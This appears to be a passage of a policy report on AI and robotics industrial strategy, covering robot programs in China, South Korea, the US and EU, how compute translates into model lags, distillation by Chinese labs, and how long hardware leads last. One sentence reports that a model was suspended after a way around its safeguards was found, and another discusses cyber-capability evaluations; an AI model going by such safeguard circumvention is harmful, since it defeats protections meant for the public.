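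More practical help followed in 2026. In June several ministries started a program for training humanoids in real workplaces, which addresses the missing step in the loop, and the state export insurer covered an AgiBot project abroad. Unitree was expected to raise 6.1 billion yuan by listing on Shanghai's stock market. Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) counts robotics among China's "new new three" strategic sectors, with AI and innovative medicine. But in November 2025 the planning agency had warned of a bubble, because more than 150 companies were making humanoids and many of the machines were similar.

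South Korea started its push later and from a smaller base. Under its June 2026 plan, the government wants to lead the world in physical AI by 2030 and rank among the top three countries in AI robots. Bae reports that the government will deploy more than 1,000 industry-specific robots a year and develop its own foundation model for physical AI within three years. Hyundai Motor Group would build a robot foundry, which would make robots to other companies' designs, and a cluster of parts makers at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast. Caixin Global also reports plans for a second humanoid base around Daegu, in the southeast, and for helping car-parts makers that want to switch to robot parts.

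A thousand robots a year is only 3% of the industrial robots that South Korea installs annually, and AgiBot ships more than a thousand in a month. The target makes more sense as a way to collect experience in many industries than to raise output, so the government would do well to choose varied sites and settle who may train on the recordings. The parts cluster could matter more. Car suppliers already make motors, gears and castings in volume, and an alternative to Chinese actuators would find buyers in America and Europe if its price were close to theirs.

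Hyundai, which has controlled the American company Boston Dynamics since 2021, gives the plan a serious robot maker. But in 2025 it announced an American factory for 30,000 robots a year, thirty times the Korean deployment target. Its carmaking in the United States and the threat of tariffs both encourage it to produce there. Li (2026), in *South Korea links physical AI, AI-RAN and data centers in export strategy*, describes a wider ambition to export robots, domestic chips, networks and data centers as one package, which would depend on Korean companies being able to supply every part.

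### The United States and the European Union

The United States entered 2026 without a national robotics strategy, although some of its general policies help. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. A company that buys a $100,000 robot arm can therefore cut that year's federal tax by up to $21,000, a saving it would otherwise have spread over several years. The deduction helps American robot users more than American robot makers, because it covers imported robots and American factories buy most of their arms from Japanese and European companies.

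In its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, the administration told the Commerce Department to work with industry on supply problems in robots and drones. In September, the department opened a Section 232 investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery, under the same law used for the chip tariff. Tariffs could protect American robot makers, but they would raise costs for the new factories the administration wants, which need robots because American wages are high.

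The European Union has mostly paid for research and adoption. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directs about €1 billion from existing programs to the use of AI across industries, including robots in manufacturing. An older partnership with industry funds research in AI, data and robotics. New machinery rules, due to apply from January 2027, require an outside assessment for some safety functions that rely on machine learning. This will slow the sale of learning robots a little but may make factory managers more willing to buy them.

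Foreign ownership is a larger problem for Europe's robot industry than regulation. The Chinese appliance company Midea has controlled Kuka, Germany's best-known robot maker, since 2017, and in October 2025 the Swiss group ABB agreed to sell its robot division to Japan's SoftBank. Europe still has demanding customers for robots. Mercedes is testing American humanoids, and BMW Group describes its learning robots as pilot projects that complement its existing automation.

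## How far more compute buys better AI

Governments spend on chips, data centers and robots because they expect more compute to give them better AI, or at least more of it. China fits that expectation least well. It has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, yet its best models trail the best American ones by only months, and occasionally one of them gets the top score on a test.

### Where the compute goes

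AI developers use compute in four main ways. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts its parameters after each batch of predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to learn which methods are worth using in a full-size training run. Finally, companies run copies of finished models for customers and for their own staff.

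Most of the compute AI labs pay for goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, which could copy methods others have tested, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A country short of chips can therefore still train a strong model by concentrating its compute on the final training run, but this leaves less for experiments and for serving customers.

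AI models' test scores have risen with training compute for over a decade, as that compute grew by several orders of magnitude, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Each further gain of similar size usually requires multiplying the compute, so going from one million chips to ten million helps about as much as going from 100,000 to one million.

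### Effective compute and the lag formula

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms and data

A training run of 10^26 operations with methods three times as efficient as last year's is worth 3 × 10^26 of last year's operations.

This gives a simple estimate of how far behind a rival is. Suppose a leader has R times a rival's compute, both use equally good methods, and the effective compute of each grows g-fold a year. After T years the rival has g^T times what it has today, and it reaches the leader's present level when g^T equals R. So

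T = ln R ÷ ln g

A leader with ten times the compute is 1 year ahead if g is 10 and 1.7 years ahead if g is 4. Faster progress (a higher g) shortens the lead, even though the leader still has ten times the compute.

The real g is probably higher than 10. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two best guesses gives a g of 50, which makes a tenfold compute lead worth about 7 months. Across the software range, it is worth between 5 and 12 months. But training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, g would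 be 25 and a tenfold lead would be worth about 9 months.

Estimates of software progress differ so much partly because they count different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers only pretraining and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices customers pay. It finds that the price of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI's higher guess adds reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability. That figure is closest to what a follower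 experiences, but some of those cheap models may have been trained on the output of expensive ones.

The formula leaves out several things that matter, including differences in how fast each side grows. Suppose the leader has seven times the rival's effective compute and grows 50-fold a year, while the rival grows 25-fold. The rival needs about 7 months to reach the leader's present level. A year later, the leader has 14 times as much as the rival, and the lag has grown to about 10 months.

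Copying the leader shortens the lag. If it cuts the compute a rival needs by a factor of three, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, and at a g of 50 the lag falls from 7 months to under 4. But the rival still has to train its model. Epoch AI assumes a typical training run lasts three months, so even a lab that understood a new method on the day it came out would be about three months behind.

The formula also requires the ratio of the compute each side puts into the models being compared, which national totals don't provide. The formula doesn't account for how many copies of a model each side can run.

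### Who gains from better algorithms

Better algorithms do not necessarily make compute less important. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that better algorithms have an access effect, because more developers can afford to reach a given capability, and a performance effect, because a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher capability than before. DeepSeek's success in matching older American models at a fraction of the training cost therefore doesn't show that compute matters less than people had thought, though many drew that conclusion.

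Suppose a follower can train a model with 10^25 operations and a leader can use 10^26, and a new method triples efficiency. The follower can now train a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 operations. The leader can train one that would have taken 3 × 10^26, a level nobody has reached. The leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute and still discovers new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

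The value of a more capable model depends on the task. A hospital that needs accurate transcripts of consultations gains little from a model that can also prove theorems, so the access effect soon gives it all the capability it needs. In research, or in a contest between hackers and defenders, being ahead remains useful however capable models become. IAPS adds that developers have always used their efficiency gains to train larger models and serve more users, and that no company working toward advanced AI has ever had enough compute.

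The leader may gain more than the follower from the same idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to improvements that help more in larger runs, and the rest to improvements that help equally at every size. The biggest of the first kind was the change from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If two developers at those two sizes had both switched, the larger one's lead in effective compute would have grown from 30-fold to about 124-fold.

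That result comes from training runs of at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolate it to 10^23. Today's largest runs use even more. The result also doesn't account for improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks have driven much of the recent progress and which don't necessarily favor large developers in the same way.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap between models by finding how long ago a leader first reached a follower's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3, 2026, using a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top score had since risen to 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights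 on November 4, and it has grown by one day each day since.

Scores jump from one model release to the next, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching the follower with the leader that scored just above it makes the lag look too short, and matching it with the one just below makes the lag look too long. Raschka uses the leader just above and compares only publicly available models, though labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

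The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about 8 months older. DeepSeek's own choice of tests made V4 look only about 2 months behind. On one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model that CAISI tested, scored 100%. On a private software test built by CAISI, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The 8-month lag was also a large gap in ability, since over the whole set GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

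*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, which are harder to prepare for, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Governments have studied the gap between open-weight and closed models most closely in hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In October, Barry reached a similar figure for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

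| Measured by | Date | Models compared with the frontier | Lag | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight | About 3 months | Broad |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese | 7 months on average since 2023, range 4 to 14 | Broad |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Broad, some of them private |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 months on average since January | Broad |
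| Import AI | July 2026 | Open-weight | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Broad |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US, open-weight) | 177 days | Broad |

The broad lags show no clear trend of followers catching up or falling behind. Epoch AI's average lag of four months in 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier gains 14 points a year on average and would take seven months to gain 8 points at that pace, so it was probably moving faster than usual. When the frontier speeds up, the lag in months can shrink even if the follower gets no closer in capability.

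The lags are also roughly what the compute gap predicts. If g is 50, a lag of 3 months implies that the leader has 2.7 times the follower's effective compute, and a lag of 8 months implies about 14 times. The national compute ratio of seven would imply a lag of 6 months. This is only a rough match because nobody knows g well, but the short lags are not evidence that compute has stopped mattering. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, finds it "surprising" that closed models didn't pull further ahead given their advantage in compute, according to 4o4 AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. He also thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

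### A forecast from 2025

In April 2025 Lennart Heim, one of the three researchers who described the access and performance effects, made a forecast that tested this reasoning. He wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. The commentary puts that advantage at roughly ten to one, but its own chart shows 77% of the world's compute in the United States and 12% in China, a ratio of a little over six to one.

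Chinese models didn't catch up in 2025. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145, against 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 147 for OpenAI's o3, which had come out that April. Evidence that they were catching up was stronger in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

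A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two government institutes asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Chinese models have thus matched American ones at some tasks, later than Heim expected, but remain well behind at others.

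Heim was right about total compute, and Chinese developers say they feel the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute than its closed rivals had. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's resources, while OpenAI could devote enormous compute to research. He put the odds of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at "20% or less", according to TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026, Part Two*. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as suggesting that the gap "is actually widening". These companies have some interest in lowering expectations, but DeepSeek also had good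 reason to present its model favorably.

Heim also argued that limited compute restricts how many Chinese companies can work at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees China's strength in its number of labs, with dozens of capable ones against three American leaders. The compute shortage doesn't seem to have stopped companies from starting, but it has kept them small. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

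### How followers close the gap

Labs behind the leaders learn from published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Knowing that something works also saves them much of the search. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a very rough 4 × 10^25 for o1. But OpenAI's researchers can read DeepSeek's papers too, so Epoch AI doubts that such copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

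Distillation helps followers more. A stronger model writes answers to a large set of questions, often including its reasoning, and the follower trains its own model to reproduce them. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into one of Alibaba's Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Distillation takes much less compute to pass on a narrow skill than broad knowledge.

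Distillation also needs little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, those amounts would cost $100,000 and $2.5 million, far less than training a leading model. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

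*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model its starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which uses compute for trial and error on tasks with checkable results. The post also argues that Chinese labs could hire experts to write the same material but distill because it is cheaper.

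American officials and companies treat distillation as a kind of theft. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the accusation is true, distillation might help explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Safeguards on American companies' public models block much of the help with hacking, so a follower would have little hacking skill to copy.

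If followers depend on the leader's models, today's lag is a poor guide to what would happen if the leader stopped releasing them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. They argue that American companies considering a slowdown need to know how fast China would advance on the homegrown part alone, which nobody has measured.

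With open weights, a follower doesn't even need to distill a model. Anyone in Europe or the Gulf can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and be three months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure without training anything, though they still need accelerators to run it.

### The same model, more copies

When two countries have equally good models, the one with more compute can run more copies. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that a country's compute determines how many it can put to work. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would have about 8% of the computing power of OpenAI's Abilene site but about 20% of its memory bandwidth, which matters more for running a model. With identical models, DeepSeek could run perhaps a fifth as many agents there as OpenAI could at Abilene.

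AI companies already use a great deal of this labor. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). That is $600,000 over 250 working days, well above the roughly $350,000 that Epoch AI gives as a junior research scientist's yearly pay at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's real cost is lower than the list price, but a lab that could afford only a tenth as much AI would have to ration its researchers' use or give them weaker models.

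Enough copies can also solve problems that a few copies would not. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), which is about a century of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a valuable hint.

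Running more agents raises the chance that one of them solves such a problem. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the decisive idea. A thousand agents then succeed about 10% of the time, and 10,000 agents about 63% of the time. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can pick out the one correct answer from thousands of wrong ones. But copies of one model share mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation suggests.

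Jobs that need many steps in sequence gain much less. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of agents and s is the share of the work that must happen in order. If s is 5%, a thousand agents finish the job 19.6 times as fast as one agent, and ten thousand finish it 20 times as fast, so ten times the compute adds almost no speed. If s is 0.1%, the speedups are 500 and 909 times. Phil Trammell made the related argument, in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

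Most work in an economy consists of many separate jobs. A bank's customers each need their own answer, and a drug company can have a different agent study each of thousands of molecules. For this kind of work, ten times the compute gets close to ten times as much done, provided there are enough customers to pay for it.

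## How long a lead in infrastructure lasts

A country with more compute than others can get more work out of equally good models, but it loses this advantage if they catch up. Governments that spend heavily on hardware are assuming that a lead in compute will last, or at least that it will last longer than a lead in models.

### The argument for infrastructure

The argument is roughly that a lead in hardware, unlike a lead in models, brings a lasting advantage. On this view, good AI models spread quickly because rivals copy the methods and anyone can download an open-weight model. Hardware spreads slowly because it takes years to build and skill to run, and whoever controls it can refuse to share it or charge a high price for it.

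*The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* (Capri, 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States. Capri expects the country to stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure under AI, however good cheap Chinese models become. He includes undersea cables and software as well as chips. American technology companies have about 70% of usable undersea cables, and in 2020 US regulators blocked the Hong Kong branch of a cable backed by Google and Meta, leaving some 13,000 kilometers of it unused on the ocean floor. He also points to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to write code for its chips, which is expensive to switch away from.

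Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA calls compute the "binding constraint" on the most capable AI. She thinks governments should treat a sale of hundreds of thousands of top chips more like an agreement on military bases than an ordinary export. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* accepts that customers can switch models far more easily than hardware, but calls it hubris to believe that the United States can "lock in" its advantage.

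### Models do spread quickly

The best Chinese and open-weight models trail the leaders by about three to eight months on most measures, and customers switch between models easily. Rhodium Group counted more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, which was 41% of the total, compared with 31% for American models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while its developers used more AI, partly by sending routine work to Chinese open-weight models.

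A short lead can still earn a lot of money if the leader keeps renewing it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its customers could have waited some months for a cheaper model of similar quality, but evidently many did not want to.

A company can also cut off access to a model faster than a government can cut off hardware. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, because the discovery of a way around its safeguards had triggered export controls. Accelerators already installed abroad would have kept working. Rhodium Group reports that the shutdown made open-weight models more attractive to foreign governments and companies, since nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded.

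### Installed compute ages fast

A stock of accelerators loses its importance faster than any other part of the infrastructure, because the world keeps buying so many more. If purchases grow r-fold every year, the latest year's share of everything ever bought is

share = 1 − 1 ÷ r

If purchases double every year, the latest year's purchases are half of all ever made. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate the share is 70%. Spending does not yet appear to be slowing. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

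A latecomer can therefore catch up quickly if it has the money. Suppose a country with no accelerators starts buying 10% of each year's output. If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the country owns 7% of the total after one year and 9% after two. Had it bought 10% every year from the beginning, it would own 10%, only about one percentage point more than the latecomer has after two years.

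If purchases grew by only 20% a year after the boom, the same latecomer would own less than 2% after one year and about 6% after five. Old accelerators would then matter until they wore out, and an early buyer would keep its lead for years.

For now, the lasting advantage is the ability to keep buying, which takes money, sites with a power connection and a good place in the suppliers' queue. American AI companies spent about five times as much on data centers as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. This continued spending matters more to the American lead than the older chips do. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. These are largely promises to buy from suppliers, so a new customer for advanced chips or memory has to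 wait behind Nvidia's orders.

### Factories, machines and software

Fabs age too, but their engineers apply what they have learned to the next one, so the leader keeps its advantage from experience. The leader can still lose its position when the technology changes, as Nikon did in lithography, but such changes come about once a decade, while accelerators change every year or two.

Software tied to one company's chips lies between the two. A company that moves its programs away from Nvidia's CUDA pays once and saves on every chip it buys afterwards. Suppose the move costs $50 million in engineering and another maker's chips are 20% cheaper. A company that spends $1 billion a year on chips recovers the cost in three months, but one that spends $10 million needs 25 years, so it stays. The largest buyers have moved much of their work, and Google does most of its computing on its own TPUs. AI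 that writes code should also make moving cheaper, which would make smaller customers more likely to switch.

| Layer | What ends a lead | How long leads have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Rivals copy methods and learn from the leader's answers | About three to eight months |
| Installed accelerators | Others buy newer chips | A year or two after buying stops, at current growth |
| Software tied to one maker's chips | Large buyers pay to move their programs | Almost 20 years for CUDA, though less securely among the largest buyers |
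| Memory chips | A challenger invests more when the technology changes | Japan nearly 20 years, South Korea more than 25 so far |
| Lithography machines | The industry adopts a different method | About 20 years so far for ASML |

### How Japan won and lost the memory industry

Memory chips are the best historical test of how long a hardware lead lasts, because the lead has changed countries twice. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how, in the early 1970s, American companies introduced a new generation of DRAM whenever Japanese companies had nearly mastered the previous one. From 1976, with government support, the Japanese companies developed two generations at once, the 16-kilobit and the 64-kilobit chip. They also spent 17.8% of sales on capital investment between 1973 and 1978, compared with 12% for American companies.

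Japanese chipmakers' main advantage was in manufacturing. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16-kilobit memory chips in 1980, those from the best American maker had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one, and the Japanese chips were cheaper. Japan's share of the market for 64-kilobit chips passed America's in 1981, and its share of all DRAM reached 80% in 1987, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Most American makers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

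South Korea's first commercial DRAM, a 64-kilobit chip, came out in 1984. A state research institute had advised the government that a chip industry needed a bigger and richer country. Samsung went ahead anyway, and American trade policy later helped it by accident. To protect its own chipmakers, the United States made an agreement with Japan in 1986 that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. The price of 256-kilobit chips, which would normally have collapsed, rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese producers earned an estimated extra $3 billion to $4 billion, and the Korean newcomers had time to recover their investments.

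Samsung overtook the Japanese companies when the industry moved from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. Each larger wafer needed 1.4 times as much investment but produced 1.8 times as many chips, so investment per chip fell by 22%. Samsung invested early, during a recession, and got discounts that raised its saving to 33%. Japanese companies were more cautious, partly because they expected better profits from custom chips. Toshiba and NEC also had to abandon their chosen memory cell design halfway through development. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and South Korea passed Japan in memory as a whole in 1999. By then Japan's share of the world market for all chips had fallen to 28%, according to the museum's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

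South Korea's lead has lasted longer than Japan's. Shin attributes this partly to Samsung's habit of investing when others cut back. Between 1993 and 2000, Samsung spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM each year as the average of its four main Japanese rivals, and at one point it was developing three generations at once. Samsung's know-how still reached a rival when a senior engineer left in 2001 and brought its production methods to the company that is now SK Hynix, which had been in deep trouble.

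A hardware lead can last for decades, but only if its owner keeps investing in it. Technical leadership alone was not enough for Japan. Today's memory shortage is helping newcomers as the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement did, by letting them sell at high prices while they learn. China's CXMT has raised its share of the world's DRAM capacity from 10% to more than 16% since 2024, according to Rhodium Group.

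Export controls keep CXMT from buying the best chipmaking machines, a disadvantage Samsung did not have. In 1989 South Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment, and its suppliers were willing to sell. China would therefore probably need longer than South Korea did to take the lead.

### Who earns the money now

Companies that make AI hardware earn far more than companies that mainly sell models. The SK Hynix figures in the table come from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

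| Latest quarter, 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (to October 25) | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK Hynix (to September 30) | About $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| Anthropic (to September 30) | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, it would have earned about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The company mainly blamed the high price of compute rented at short notice. It also gave up about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters through lower prices and discounts. It pays more when compute is scarce and charges less when rival models improve, as one would expect if the infrastructure argument is right.

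High profits are weak evidence of a lasting advantage, though. SK hynix lost 7.73 trillion won on revenue of 32.77 trillion in 2023, when it was already Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, a position close to a chokepoint (SK hynix, 2024). In the third quarter of 2026 it earned 83.33 trillion won, almost eleven times its 2023 loss. An earlier slump nearly ended the company, which The Globalist's *Memory Loss* (2002) described as "going broke".

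These swings come from the cost of fabs. When prices are high, every memory maker builds, and the new capacity all arrives at once a few years later. Suppose a chip costs $3 to make, of which $2 pays for the fab and $1 for materials, power and wages. If the price falls to $1.50, the maker loses $1.50 on each chip it sells, but it would lose $2 if it stopped the line, because it owes the money for the fab either way. So every maker keeps producing, and the price stays low until demand catches up or one of them goes bankrupt.

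SK Hynix expects the current shortage to last through 2030, and its long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao sees a business built on contracts replacing the old pattern, but only "for now". The contracts will be tested when customers can buy the same memory for less elsewhere.

The hardware companies' future income also depends on the model companies. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can pay only if its sales grow enormously. If they don't, the owners of its data centers will have to rent aging chips to someone else.

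Nvidia's profits also attract competitors, including some of its customers. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-center revenue in the quarter. Google and Amazon, two of the biggest, design their own accelerators, which becomes more worthwhile whenever Nvidia raises its prices.

### Using a chokepoint wears it out

The more likely a buyer thinks a cutoff is, the more it will spend on a substitute. Suppose a cutoff would cost it $50 billion. If it puts the risk at 1% a year, a substitute is worth up to $500 million a year. After seeing the seller cut off someone else, it may put the risk at 10%, which makes a substitute worth up to $5 billion a year. Using a chokepoint once can therefore prompt investment in many substitutes, including some in countries the seller never meant to threaten.

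Chinese suppliers are narrowing the foreign lead in chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group compared the Chinese sales of the five largest foreign suppliers with those of the five largest Chinese ones over the seven quarters after mid-2024. Foreign sales fell at an annual rate of 3%, while Chinese suppliers' sales grew at 36%. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the market. If the whole market moved at those two rates, Chinese suppliers would catch up in a little over three years. It will probably take longer, because stockpiling had inflated foreign sales just before they fell, and nobody in China can yet replace ASML's best machines. Still, the Chinese memory maker YMTC, which the United States put on its Entity List in 2022, had 13% of the world market for flash storage chips by early 2026.

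Government purchasing rules can build rivals, as denial can. China reportedly told its phone networks to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and more than 90% for 5G. The two companies had almost no share of the world market in the early 2000s, and Chinese suppliers now sell as much radio equipment as suppliers from the United States and its partners combined. A large home market that the government can direct seems to be enough to wear down a foreign lead in about 20 years.

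Some chokepoints last much longer. China restricted exports of germanium, a metal used in optical fiber, in 2023 and still accounts for about 79% of world production. Few investors will build a plant elsewhere because the market is so small and China could ruin them by lifting its restrictions and cutting the price. Rare earths pose a similar problem on a larger scale, since a new mine outside China takes about eight years to develop. China has accounted for about 90% of the growth in world supply since 2020, despite other countries' efforts to diversify. A chokepoint lasts longest when alternative sources are slow to build, the owner can undercut them, and no single buyer is big enough to support one alone.

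An owner can also protect a chokepoint by not using it to withhold supply, as South Korea has promised for its memory. Capri expects the same of Taiwan, because both want to keep their earnings. The owner then gets income and goodwill from its position but gives up the option of denying others access.

Rostoum instead proposes updating controls faster than the other side can get around them. This can work for a while, because the target builds a substitute for last year's product. But Japan overcame the same problem in the 1970s by working on the next generation before it had finished the current one. If controls keep tightening, the target also learns that it can never rely on the supplier again.

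### The case for spreading AI instead

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every industry can use, matters most once it has spread through the whole economy. Electricity is the standard example, as he explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. He disputes the idea that leading an industry makes a country powerful. Drezner (2025) summarizes Ding's test of a rising power in *Book Review Roundtable • Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* as whether its institutions are flexible enough to spread innovations across most sectors.

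Ding's evidence comes from the past three industrial revolutions. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he credits Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands in the first to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the wider economy, rather than to cotton textiles, the period's famous industry. The case of memory chips fits his account of the late 20th century. Japan dominated that industry, one of the most admired of the time, but the United States used computers more widely and remained the stronger economy.

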